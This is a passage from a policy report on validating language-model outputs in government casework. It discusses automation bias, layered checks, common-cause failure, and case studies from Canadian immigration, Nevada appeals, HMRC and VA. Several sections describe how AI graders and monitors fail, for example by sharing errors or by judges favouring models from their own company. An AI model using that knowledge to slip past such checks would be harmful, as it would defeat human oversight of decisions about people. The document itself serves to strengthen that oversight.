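A related method directly limits selective risk, the error rate among accepted fields. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026) describes a design for processing financial documents in which the operator sets the highest acceptable rate. Software then uses cases with known answers to find a threshold that keeps the accepted fields within this limit, and sends all other fields to people.

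Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, tested such budgets on 13,859 fields that Claude Sonnet 5 had extracted from 800 receipts. Automatic marking counted 49 per cent of the fields as correct. The system accepted about 33 per cent of the fields with a budget of 10 per cent, and about 12 per cent with a budget of 5 per cent.

The error rate stayed within the error budget on average but exceeded it in about half of 40 random splits of the data. When people checked 149 of the fields accepted under the 10 per cent budget, they found only two errors. The automatic marking had counted some correct values as wrong, which made the system stricter than necessary.

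#### Why government caseloads may break the guarantee

These guarantees require the calibration cases and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. In government work, this condition can fail when a new law brings claims unlike any in the calibration set, or when a supplier replaces the model. It can also fail because calibration cases need known answers and so are usually closed, while the most disputed cases may still be under appeal.

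Cases can also arrive in groups, such as a hundred letters that one advice centre wrote from the same template. Gurram similarly found that fields from the same receipt tended to be right or wrong together, so the calibration data held only about half as much information as the same number of independent fields would. Under a stricter guarantee that treated each receipt as one case, the system could accept only 6 per cent of fields on average, and none in nearly half of the splits.

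An agency can recalibrate the threshold using recent cases, but people first have to establish the correct answers to them. After a sudden change, the old threshold will stay in use until people have done this for enough new cases.

### Faults in the input that all models share

If the OCR software misreads 14 Mill Road as 41 Mill Road, a second model that receives the same text will probably confirm the wrong address. Repeated runs and votes will also produce the same error, and the confidence score may be high.

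A faulty reference record can make graders miss errors they would otherwise catch. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, gave graders answers citing internet standards that newer ones had replaced. The graders saw the titles, dates and summaries of both the old and new standards. In some tests they also saw a record of which standards were still in force, but the researchers had removed half the replacements from it. The table shows how many of the 24 affected errors each grader caught.

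| Grader | Texts only | Texts and incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

With a correct record, the graders caught nearly every error, but a simple lookup would catch them too. When warned that the record was incomplete, every grader except Gemma caught most of the errors it had missed without the warning. The warning also brought back false alarms about standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced.

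Missing pages would cause a similar problem. If a grader had received the same first 10,000 characters as the Veterans Affairs contract tool, it would have had no description of the ceiling lifts either. Giving one grader the full contract would probably have helped more than adding several graders that were missing the same pages.

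## Review by officials

Agencies often present human review as their main safeguard. ICE says that officers validate addresses before acting, and the Home Office says that caseworkers read all the evidence before deciding. An official who reviews the letter about unpaid rent can open the original scan, phone the woman who wrote it, or ask a colleague whether another office already has her case, while a second model usually has only the text that software sends it.

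*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three roles for reviewing officials. An official "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" monitors the system and steps in on exceptions, and one "over the loop" sets the system's objectives and reviews its overall performance. Approving each decision protects people only if the official notices the errors.

### What a reviewer needs

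| Need | For the invented letter | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| The source | The scan, next to the extracted record | The official can judge only whether the record looks plausible |
| Time | Enough to read the whole letter | The official skims it and approves the record |
| Knowledge | That unpaid rent belongs in "Financial hardship" | "Change of address" seems reasonable |
| Authority | Permission to change the queue | The official sees the error but has to let it pass |
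| A reason to doubt | A warning that the date was hard to read | Every field gets the same quick glance |

A review can fail if just one of these is missing. The VA employees who defended contracts during the earlier cuts knew what the contracts were for, but sometimes had too little time to explain it.

Time is often what reviewing officials lack most. Immigration lawyer Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed points to internal Canadian figures suggesting that officers spend under two minutes on each temporary residence application, according to New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*. At 250 words a minute, an officer could read about one page in that time. Another lawyer told Daily Hive of a case in which the reasons for a refusal had exactly the same timestamp as the processing of the application. The officer may have considered the file earlier, but the record does not show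 this.

Software can also limit what the reviewer sees. Canadian immigration officers use a tool called Chinook to view application data and prepare reasons. Karas and Asadi (2026) explain in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* that a decision can be unreasonable in law if the tool showed the officer only part of the file.

### Automation bias and rare errors

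Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny. It leads to two kinds of error, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes in a summary of the research. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by approving the wrong queue. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. An official who reads only the letters that a scanner has flagged risks errors of omission.

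A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises, explained over-reliance on machines as a problem of attention. People have a limited amount of it and give less to a task that a machine seems to be handling well. Language models may make this worse because their fluent explanations make both right and wrong answers more credible.

A more accurate model also gives reviewers less practice at finding errors. If an official takes ten minutes to review a record and 1 per cent of records are wrong, the official will come across an error about once every 17 hours. If the error rate falls to 0.1 per cent, that becomes once every 167 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work. People tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, as also happens when people search X-ray images for rare items.

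The table shows what this could mean for 1,000 records. The catch rates are invented.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong records before review | 50 | 10 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 80% | 40% |
| Errors caught | 40 | 4 |
| Errors left | 10 | 6 |
| Reading time per error caught | 4 hours | 42 hours |

The newer model still leaves fewer errors after review, but the improvement is much smaller than the fivefold fall in its own mistakes. The reviewers spend just as long reading but catch far fewer errors. The agency might do better to have them read fewer records more carefully.

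Reviewers can also trust a system too little. If most of its warnings are false, they may start to ignore even the correct ones.

### Experiments on human review

There is little direct evidence on how well officials review language model output in real cases. Most experiments use simpler advice, such as a score or a suggested answer, and many study members of the public rather than officials.

In three experiments in the Netherlands that closely resembled real public decisions, participants received advice from either an algorithm or a human expert. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. In the second experiment, 904 citizens followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about a group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. This pattern did not appear in the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. They may have been unusually wary, because the experiment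 took place shortly after a scandal over an algorithm that had led authorities to discriminate against parents claiming childcare benefits.

These results leave open whether officials will catch a model's mistakes. An official who accepts bad advice as readily from a colleague as from a computer has no special bias towards computers, but still approves the wrong decision.

Other experiments found that advice can do harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes one on pretrial risk scores, which courts use when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Seeing the score did not make participants' decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in those decisions. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a hiring experiment in which participants chose three of five candidates to interview, first without advice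 and then with simulated AI suggestions, some of them racially biased. Participants' choices mirrored the bias. Four of the five candidates were equally qualified, so the applications gave participants little reason to reject a biased suggestion.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared automation bias, measured as following incorrect advice from an AI system, among members of the US public and cadets at the West Point military academy. The rate was 9.0 per cent for the public and 3.9 per cent for the cadets. The two groups differ in many ways, so military training may not be the reason. The experiment measured only errors of commission.

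The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions from an AI system if a correction took extra work, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. Many review screens discourage corrections in the same way, because approving a record takes one click but changing it means filling in a form.

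Laboratory studies may overstate automation bias among experienced staff. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of it in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, who had no stake in the task and a reason to finish quickly. The four that found no automation bias all tested experts on tasks from their own field, and three other studies of experts on realistic tasks found only weak evidence of it. This is encouraging for agencies whose reviewers know the work, though less so if those reviewers are as pressed for time as the online workers.

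### The Canadian permanent residence refusal

In February 2026, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) refused Kémy Adé permanent residence. Adé, a health scientist from France with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing, was a postdoctoral researcher at McMaster University in Ontario. The refusal letter said that Adé's job duties did not match the Canadian work experience in the application.

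The duties in the letter were those of an electrical assembler. They included "wiring and assembling control circuits" and building robot panels, according to Peoples Gazette's *Canada rejects Nigerian's permanent residence application* (2026), which retells a March Toronto Star report. *When AI gets it wrong* (Powell, 2026) explains that Adé had never done this work or mentioned it in the application.

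A notice in the letter said that the department had used generative AI to help process the application and that an officer had verified all the generated content. The notice added that generative AI "was not used to make or recommend a decision", according to a Toronto Star passage quoted in *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, a post by haroldbasset on the technology site Slashdot.

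#### Who or what made the mistake

Adé's lawyer, Luka Vukelic, believes the AI "hallucinated my client's job description". Two academics state this as fact in a Policy Options article. But nobody has published the model's output or the documents it received, and at least three explanations are possible.

| Possible origin | How the duties could have reached the letter | Record that would confirm it |
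|---|---|---|
| The model | It invented them while summarising the work history | A correct input and a wrong output |
| The file | It contained another person's document or the wrong occupation code | The documents and codes that the model received |
| The officer | The officer pasted text from another case or chose the wrong template | A correct output and a log of later edits |

Moving2Canada, an immigration advice site, gives a version of the second explanation. It says IRCC used a different occupation code from the one in Adé's application, but acknowledges that it may be missing information.

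The duties are weak evidence against pure invention. A model embellishing an immunologist's employment letter would be more likely to add laboratory work than robot panels. The text seems easier to explain if the model or the officer had another applicant's document or the wrong code. Two faults could also have combined. A model given a wrong code and no employment letter might have written typical duties for that code.

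Officials can produce text without a source even when they don't use AI. *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026) reports that a Canadian federal judge overturned a refugee tribunal's decision in November 2026 because it quoted a court ruling that did not exist. The invented quotation answered the central question in the case, whether criminal harassment counts as a serious crime. The refugee's lawyer blamed carelessness and did not think AI was involved, although the error looks like a typical AI hallucination. The tribunal's parent body tells its members not to use AI for their decisions.

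The source of Adé's error is therefore unknown, but the review clearly failed. The letter went out with duties that contradicted the application, and anyone who compared the two would have noticed. If the error came from the model or the file, the officer missed it during verification, and if the officer added the wrong text afterwards, the verification came too early.

#### The department's account

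IRCC said that a human officer made the decision and that generative AI played no role in the process. In its 2025 briefing note *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*, IRCC says that it does not allow generative AI "in support of decision-making on client applications" but does use it to create summaries.

Both statements can be true if the department counts a summary as administrative work. IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published the same month as the refusal, lists creating summaries and producing documents as low-risk tasks outside the decision-making process. But the officer refused Adé because of the duties in the letter. If those duties came from an AI summary, so did the ground for refusal, whoever made the final decision.

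The strategy also commits staff to validating AI-generated information "against reliable sources". The department has not explained what the officer compared in this case. An officer could check that a summary reads well, or that it agrees with the occupation code or the employer's letter, but only comparing it with the letter would reliably have caught the error.

A senator asked in April how the government would prevent AI mistakes from harming qualified applicants. Pierre Moreau, who represents the government in the Senate, replied that AI sorts files but makes no decisions, according to the Senate of Canada's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). When the senator asked whether faulty sorting could deny someone a human review, Moreau said the department was "not triaging people". But the department's strategy describes AI tools that triage applications by complexity.

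The department reopened the file after Vukelic asked it to reconsider. Adé could find the error because the letter stated the duties. If the letter had said only that the work experience was insufficient, the error might have gone unnoticed. Since 26 May 2026, the department has sent the deciding officer's notes with most refusals of permanent residence, according to IRCC's *Explaining application refusals*.

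### Nevada's unemployment appeals

People in Nevada who appeal a decision on unemployment benefits get a hearing before a referee, a state employee who then writes a ruling. The state's employment department hired Google to build a tool that reads the hearing transcript and documents, looks up the law and drafts the ruling. The referee has to approve the draft.

Nevada's contract for an AI tool for unemployment appeals requires 90 per cent of decisions to be correct, as judged by state workers, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. The state wants the actual rate to be somewhat higher. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and did not gather information from all the documents.

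A referee can find a wrong law by looking up the citation, but has to remember a missing document or go through the file.

The department's director, Christopher Sewell, said both problems had been fixed but teaching the tool to make accurate rulings was taking "a lot longer than we thought". He also said people review everything the department does with AI. Two state workers take part in each case, though the department has not said whether the second worker checks the draft independently.

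#### How much time the tool saves

The department says the tool can cut a three-hour process to as little as five minutes, according to *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent by the consultant Bryan Driscoll. The five minutes don't include the referee's review, which takes another 10 to 30 minutes.

Let *T* be the time a referee needs to write a ruling without the tool, *D* the time the tool needs for a draft, and *R* the time for review. Then

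time saved = *T* − (*D* + *R*)

The table shows the minutes saved when *D* is five minutes. A negative number means that the tool makes the work slower.

| Time without the tool | 5-minute review | 10-minute review | 30-minute review | 60-minute review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 5 | 0 | −20 | −50 |
| 1 hour | 50 | 45 | 25 | −5 |
| 3 hours | 170 | 165 | 145 | 115 |

When a ruling takes three hours to write, the tool saves a lot of time even if the referee spends an hour reviewing the draft. For a ruling that takes 15 minutes, it helps only if the referee can check the draft in under ten. The department could therefore reserve the tool for complex appeals, although it probably also makes the most mistakes in those.

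The referee also has to replace bad drafts. If a share *q* of drafts is so wrong that the referee starts again, the tool saves time only when

*T* > (*D* + *R*) / (1 − *q*)

With 10 per cent of drafts unusable and a 30-minute review, the tool saves time only on rulings that would otherwise take more than about 39 minutes.

A full check could take much longer than 30 minutes. People speak at about 150 words a minute and read at about 250, so the transcript of a one-hour hearing takes about 36 minutes to read. Some hearings last five hours, and their transcripts would take three hours to read. But referees conducted the hearing themselves, so they may notice a false statement without rereading anything.

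A shorter review can also let more errors through. If the tool only just meets its target, 100 of 1,000 drafts will be wrong. Suppose referees catch 50 of them in a 10-minute review and 90 in a 30-minute review (these catch rates are invented). The longer review takes 333 more hours in total and prevents 40 more wrong rulings, which is about eight extra hours for each one prevented. That seems worthwhile if a wrong ruling costs someone several weeks of income.

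Driscoll argues that workplace pressure discourages referees from rejecting drafts, because one who often does so becomes "the bottleneck". State senator Skip Daly fears that referees will come to rely on the tool. "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it," Daly said.

#### Is the tool in use?

Accounts differ on when the tool launched. In May 2025 the employment department's chief information officer, Carl Stanfield, spoke as if referees were already using the tool, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals*. Stanfield said it produced a decision in two minutes and the referee spent another three to five minutes checking it. But in 2026 the Nevada Independent reported that the tool was still in testing and would go into use "in the coming weeks". Driscoll later wrote that the state had rolled it out.

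The accounts also differ on timing. In Stanfield's account, the five minutes roughly cover both drafting and review, but in the later one they cover only the draft. Review time has therefore risen from 3–5 minutes to 10–30 minutes, perhaps because testing led the department to check more carefully.

Route Fifty also reports a state estimate that the process is four times faster. Cutting drafting from three hours to five minutes would make that step 36 times faster, so the estimate may also include the hearing, which the tool does not shorten. If a hearing takes 53 minutes, for example, the total time would fall from 233 minutes to 58, which is about four times faster.

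The state does not appear to have published results from live appeals, such as how often referees change a draft or a higher authority overturns a ruling. The backlog is not a good measure of the tool's success. Stanfield said in 2025 that the department had nearly caught up, but the tool may not have been in regular use by then.

### Ways to organise a review

An agency can change how officials review cases without changing the model. The table compares the staff time for 1,000 cases, assuming an official takes 20 minutes to read and decide a case, five minutes to check an output, and one minute to compare two answers or write a reason.

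| Design | What officials do | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | Read the output and check it against the source | 83 hours |
| Source first | Decide from the source, then compare with the output | 350 hours |
| Independent double review | Two officials decide separately, then compare | 683 hours, plus time to settle disagreements |
| Planted errors | Ordinary review, with 40 extra cases known to be wrong | 87 hours, plus time to write them |
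| Random audit | Ordinary review, with 5% of cases decided again from the source | 101 hours |
| Recorded reasons | Ordinary review, with a written reason for every verdict | 100 hours |

#### Reading the source first

*Trusting the Tool* notes that asking people to decide before they see the machine's advice reduces over-reliance. The official then has their own answer to compare with the output, and a reason to doubt the output if the two differ. This could also help officials catch omissions, because someone who has just read about a landlord's deadline may notice that the summary doesn't mention it.

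Under this rule, the official does all the reading that the model was supposed to save. Applying the rule only to the facts that decide the case would take less time. In the Canadian refusal, the officer could have written one line about Adé's job from the employer's letter before opening any generated text.

If officials have to see the output first, the system can at least make it easy to check. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the output is much easier than doing the task alone. A link to the relevant line of a letter therefore seems more useful than a generated paragraph justifying the answer.

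#### Independent double review

Adding a second official, like adding a second model, helps little if both miss the same errors. Two officials are more likely to do so when they start from the same convincing draft.

To keep the reviews independent, neither official should see the other's verdict, and ideally at least one should not see the model's output. When they disagree, a third person can examine the case. Disagreements can also reveal unclear instructions. Double review is too expensive for every letter, but may be reasonable for decisions on asylum or detention.

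#### Planted errors

Airports test security staff by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of real bags. An agency can similarly mix records with known errors into a reviewer's queue. The reviewer then sees errors more often, and the agency can measure how many of the known errors the reviewer catches.

Suppose reviewers find 70 of 100 planted errors and correct 21 real ones in the same period. If they are equally good at finding both kinds, there were about 30 real errors, and they missed about nine. With only 100 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 78 per cent.

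The estimate of how many errors officials catch will be too high if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. A developer might plant an impossible date but not think to leave a child out of a record or add a document from another applicant's file. The software also has to remove every planted case before it leads to a payment or a letter. There seems to be little published evidence on using planted errors to test how well officials review the output of government language models.

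#### Random audits

An audit should include cases that reviewers approved, because nobody else is likely to look at those again. The auditor should decide each case from the source before seeing the earlier decision. Otherwise, the same bias can affect the audit.

An agency cannot rely on staff to report errors instead, as the handful of reports about the UK asylum tool suggests.

Audits also need to continue after launch, because reviewers' behaviour changes. A 2018 study of judges in Kentucky, cited in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, found that the judges adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their earlier habits. An audit in the first month would have misrepresented how they used the tool.

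#### Recorded reasons

In some systems, officials have to give a reason only when they reject the output. This makes agreeing easier than disagreeing, and in the experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to make corrections when doing so took extra effort. Requiring a reason for accepting the output as well removes this difference in effort.

The reason should include something the official could know only from the source. In the Canadian case, writing "Employer's letter, page 2: immunology research" would have required the officer to open the letter, while "I have verified the content" would not have prevented the error. The department should not let the model write the reason. Even then, officials who are short of time may use stock phrases.

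Written reasons also let the person concerned check the facts. Adé knew their own job and had good reason to read the letter carefully. An agency could show people the extracted facts before it decides, which would catch many wrong addresses, dates and job descriptions at little cost. This would work less well for people who cannot read the language or have no fixed address, and some applicants might dispute correct facts.

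### When people and models do better together

The case for combining people and models is that they make different mistakes, as in the study of ultrasound reports, so each could catch the other's errors.

Suppose that, out of 1,000 records, a model gets 50 wrong and an official gets 60 wrong. If they work separately and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only about three records. Comparing their answers would flag about 104 disagreements for a second official. If that official resolves 95 per cent of these correctly, about eight errors will remain in total, far fewer than the model or the first official made.

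If the official instead sees the model's answers first and catches only half of its errors, 25 remain, three times as many as with separate work but still fewer than the official's 60. Even a reviewer with considerable automation bias can therefore leave fewer errors than an official without AI, as long as the reviewer doesn't change too many correct answers. Critics of human review often compare it with a perfect reviewer, though the alternative may be a tired official working without AI.

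The advantage disappears if the model misleads people on cases they would have got right. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists' accuracy fell when they saw an AI's wrong answer. In the trial of cardiac arrest alerts, the alerts did not clearly help dispatchers. An agency can test which effect is stronger in its own work by having officials decide a sample of closed cases with and without the model, then comparing both sets of decisions with carefully checked answers.

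## Combining the checks and testing the whole system

An agency that uses several checks needs to know how many errors get past all of them. Suppose a system processes 1,000,000 records a year and gets 2 per cent of them, or 20,000, wrong. The table shows how many errors remain after all the checks under two sets of assumptions. All the figures are illustrative.

| Layer | Caught, with independent checks and careful officials | Errors left | Caught, with overlapping checks and trusting officials | Errors left |
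|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20,000 | – | 20,000 |
| Software | 70% | 6,000 | 70% | 6,000 |
| Second model | 50% | 3,000 | 10% | 5,400 |
| Officials | 60% | 1,200 | 30% | 3,780 |

The residual error rate, the share of records still wrong after every check, is 0.12 per cent with careful officials and about 0.38 per cent with trusting ones. For *N* records with an error rate *e*, and three checks that catch shares *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃ of the errors that reach them,

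errors left = *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*₁)(1 − *c*₂)(1 − *c*₃)

Developers can easily put the wrong shares into this formula. If they test the second model by itself on all 20,000 errors, it might catch 10,000, or 50 per cent. But if software already catches 9,400 of those 10,000, such as impossible dates, the second model adds only 600, or 10 per cent of the 6,000 errors that reach it.

The calculation also assumes that officials review every record. At five minutes each, a million records would take about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for about 40 people. If careful officials read only a random tenth of the records, they would catch 180 of the 3,000 errors that reach this stage and leave 2,820.

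False alarms add up too. If the software and the second model each stop 1 per cent of the correct records they check, staff have to clear about 19,500 correct records. Those two layers catch only 17,000 wrong records, even if the checks are independent.

### Common-cause failure

Safety engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault disables several safeguards at once. After a review of events from 1980 to 1995, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission told reactor operators that such faults "can be a major cause of system failure" in systems with many backups. Its notice refers to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where the backup pumps started as designed but no water got through for several minutes because valves on both of their water lines were closed.

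Engineers often estimate the effect with the beta factor, *β*, which is the share of a component's failures that affect all the components at once. If ten backups each fail 1 per cent of the time and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is 1 in 10²⁰. If *β* is just 1 per cent, the chance is about 1 in 10,000, and adding an eleventh backup would barely change it.

The same happens in a data path. Suppose that 1,000 of the 20,000 errors come from OCR software misreading the page, and that every later check uses only the misread text. With careful officials, the three checks catch 94 per cent of the other 19,000 errors and leave 1,140, so 2,140 remain in total. A fourth check that uses the same text and catches half of those 1,140 would bring the total down to 1,570. A single check against the original scan could bring the total below 1,000, which no number of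 checks on the misread text could do.

Engineers usually address this with diversity, which means using safeguards that work in different ways. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024) applies this to hidden design defects in reactors' digital control systems, since two copies of the same program would have the same defect.

Different kinds of automated checks can make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language model graders with decision models, which are cheaper and faster automated judges. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even when set to reason at length, so running the two kinds one after the other gained little. The study could not determine whether the shared errors came from similar training, overly literal reading or conventions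 that the marking instructions never stated. If the instructions omit necessary conventions, replacing the grader won't help.

When an agency designs its checks, it can list what each one depends on, such as the scan, the pages the system sends, the reference record or the written rules. Anything listed under every check could make them all fail together.

### The order of the layers

If each check catches the same errors whatever the order, the order does not change how many errors survive, because an error survives only when every check misses it. The order does affect the cost, but running the cheapest check first saves little, because software that catches 14,000 errors in a million records still passes on over 98 per cent of them. Letting records that pass an early check skip later ones saves more. If software can confirm every important field of 600,000 records against an official register,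 officials need to read only the other 400,000.

Some checks have to come at a particular point. Before the model runs, software should test whether all the pages are there. It should also compare each value with its source before a later step uses that value. Officials may read less carefully when they know a record has already passed two checks, which is another reason to have them read the source first.

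### Safe defaults

A default is what the system does when a check fails or cannot run. Developers sometimes choose one without noticing, for example by writing a program that stops a record only if the second model returns "fail". If the second model is offline, it returns nothing and every record goes through.

| Fault | Risky default | Safer default |
|---|---|---|
| The second model does not answer | The record counts as approved | Software tries again, then sends the record to a person |
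| The official register is offline | Software skips the comparison | The record waits, unless delay would harm someone |
| The review queue is full | Software releases the oldest cases unread | The agency adds staff or slows the automated intake |
| An emergency call is inaudible | The call gets ordinary priority | The call goes straight to a dispatcher |

#### Suspending first and asking later

Stopping a case can do more harm than letting it continue. In August 2025 the UK tax authority, HMRC, expanded a search for people who had left the country but still received Child Benefit. It used no language model. HMRC matched claims against Home Office travel data and suspended payments while families proved they lived in the UK. By the end of December it had restored payments to 17,048 of the 23,794 claimants under enquiry, according to PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims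 after data sharing bungle* (2026). The problem cases included residents of Northern Ireland who had flown home through the Republic of Ireland.

In a 2024 pilot, HMRC first checked payroll tax records for signs that the claimant still worked in the UK. This check removed 12 per cent of the matches, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). HMRC dropped the check for the rollout, and the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* says this led to "much higher levels" of eligible people losing payments.

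The missing check probably explains only part of the harm. At the pilot's rate, it would have spared about 2,900 of the 23,794 claimants, far fewer than the 17,048 who got their payments back. HMRC's default of suspending payments before asking families mattered more. If it had asked first, the same bad matches would have led to extra paperwork for families instead of lost income.

HMRC has since restored the payroll check and says it will contact families first, according to The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit*. The check still doesn't help people who are self-employed or live on benefits.

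HMRC's main financial measure, the return on its spending, did not reveal any of this. The National Audit Office reports an estimated return of £14 for every £1 spent, when the government usually expects at least £3. That ratio leaves out the weeks that families spent without the money.

#### Wrong denials and wrong approvals

A person who wrongly loses a benefit may be unable to pay rent while an appeal runs. When an agency grants a benefit by mistake, it may never find out, because the recipient has little reason to complain. The agency can therefore require a human decision and give the person a chance to respond before any denial, and audit approvals at random.

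VA's automated system for survivors of veterans who died from service-related conditions works partly this way. It extracts data from scanned death certificates and application forms, then applies fixed rules. If a claim meets every rule, the system can grant the benefit without human involvement. All other claims go to staff, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026).

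This protects survivors from automatic denials, but wrong approvals still get through. Task & Purpose reported one case in which the system, within two days, wrongly approved $22,692 for the family of a veteran who had died of heart disease.

A rule against automatic denials protects claimants less when a tool prepares the evidence for a human decision. Margarita Devlin, a senior VA official, told Congress that the AI in the department's claims software "does not make any decisions and will not deny a claim", according to Government Executive (2026). In *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar* (Hogan, 2026), VA employees say that an automated tool for reviewing claims makes mistakes that can delay benefits or cause them to be denied. Both statements could be true of the same tool, because an official who relies on it may refuse a claim if it fails to find a medical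 record.

In enforcement, a wrong "yes" usually does more harm than a wrong "no", because it can send officers to a stranger's home. The default for an uncertain address should therefore be to take no action until someone has confirmed it.

### Testing before launch

A useful test starts with a random sample of the agency's own recent cases, including bad scans and unfinished forms. Two officials independently check each case against the source to establish the correct answers. Developers should tune the system on one part of the sample and keep the rest for the final test. Otherwise they may end up with a prompt that works only on the sampled cases.

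Using a second model to produce the answer key is cheaper but can distort the results. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company, because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given. They underrated models more accurate than themselves, so an agency could reject the better of two systems.

The test should cover the whole data path, from the paper letter to the final decision. If developers type the test letters themselves, they will not find the errors that come from scanning handwriting.

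The next step is parallel running, in which the system processes live cases but the officials who decide them don't see its output. Scotland's ambulance service did this when it ran a language model on copies of emergency calls. After the run, staff compare the system's results with the officials' decisions and examine the differences. They should also examine some cases where the two agree, since both may be wrong.

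Parallel running cannot show how officials will behave once they see the output. The agency can learn that by introducing the system in a few offices while others work as before. The trial needs the same safeguards as the eventual service. HMRC's pilot had a check that the rollout lacked. In the UK asylum pilot, specialists read every summary before a caseworker did, but they no longer do this.

### How many test cases are enough

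A test without any errors doesn't prove that a system makes none. If the true error rate is *p*, each random case has a 1 − *p* chance of being correct, so the chance of finding no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest error rate that would still produce a clean test 5 per cent of the time is the solution of

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

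*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

Under the rule of three, an agency that finds no errors in *n* cases can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is at most about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a medical article that recommends the rule to surgeons, traces it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley on whether everything is all right if nothing goes wrong.

A system that makes no errors in 100 test cases could still have an error rate of 3 per cent. To show that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, an agency needs about 3,000 test cases without an error, and even a rate of 0.1 per cent would mean 1,000 wrong records in a million. If the system makes one error in the test, the agency needs many more cases.

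| Errors found | 95% upper limit | Cases needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / *n* | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 / *n* | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3 / *n* | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5 / *n* | 10,500 |

These limits assume that the cases are a random sample and independent of each other, and that the reviewers notice every error. They are upper limits, not estimates of the error rate. A system with no errors found in 100 cases may well have an error rate far below 3 per cent, but a test of that size cannot show it.

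#### The asylum pilot

In the UK pilot of asylum summaries, caseworkers logged 334 cases with the tool. If reviewers had checked all 334 decisions and found no error caused by a summary, the true rate of such errors could still have been about 0.9 per cent.

The actual evidence is weaker, because the Home Office reviewed only a "dip-sample" of the decisions and has not said how many it contained. Reviewers linked no fault to the tool, but if they checked 50 decisions, for example, the true rate of such faults could still be about 6 per cent. The department recommended continuous monitoring and a full evaluation after launch.

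#### Results by subgroup

Small groups need enough test cases of their own. If only 60 letters in a sample of 3,000 are handwritten, and the system makes no mistakes on them, its error rate on handwriting could still be 5 per cent. In the asylum pilot, the department found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but had too few cases to test every characteristic fully.

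An agency can deal with this by sampling more cases from the groups it worries about. VA's inspector general suspected that the automated survivor system made more mistakes when the cause of death was high blood pressure. About 1,000 of the 8,488 grants were for such deaths, so an ordinary random sample of 160 would have contained around 19. The inspectors instead sampled 80 blood pressure cases and 80 others. To calculate overall rates, they weighted each blood pressure case to represent about 13 grants and each other case to represent about 94.

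### Monitoring after launch

#### Random audits

The VA review is a good example of an audit, although the system under review used extraction and fixed rules rather than a language model. The inspectors had no part in running the system, chose their cases at random and published their margins of error.

Reviewers found wrong payments in nine of the 160 decisions. After weighting, this came to about 5 per cent of grants, but the plausible range was wide, so the VA Office of Inspector General reported only that the rate was at least 2 per cent. None of the 160 decisions listed the evidence properly. Reviewers can find a fault that affects every record by checking only a few cases, provided they look for it.

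VA's own reviewers used a checklist for automated claims that covered whether the system had extracted the data correctly, followed its rules and made the right decision to grant, but left out most of what the law requires in a decision letter. An analyst had reported the missing evidence in April 2020, and the department closed the report the same month without changing anything. When the inspectors looked at 20 newer decisions from September and October 2025, they found similar errors.

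VA disputed some of the findings but agreed to revise the checklist. The VA Office of Inspector General closed the checklist recommendation in July 2026 but still lists the recommendation to repair the automation as open.

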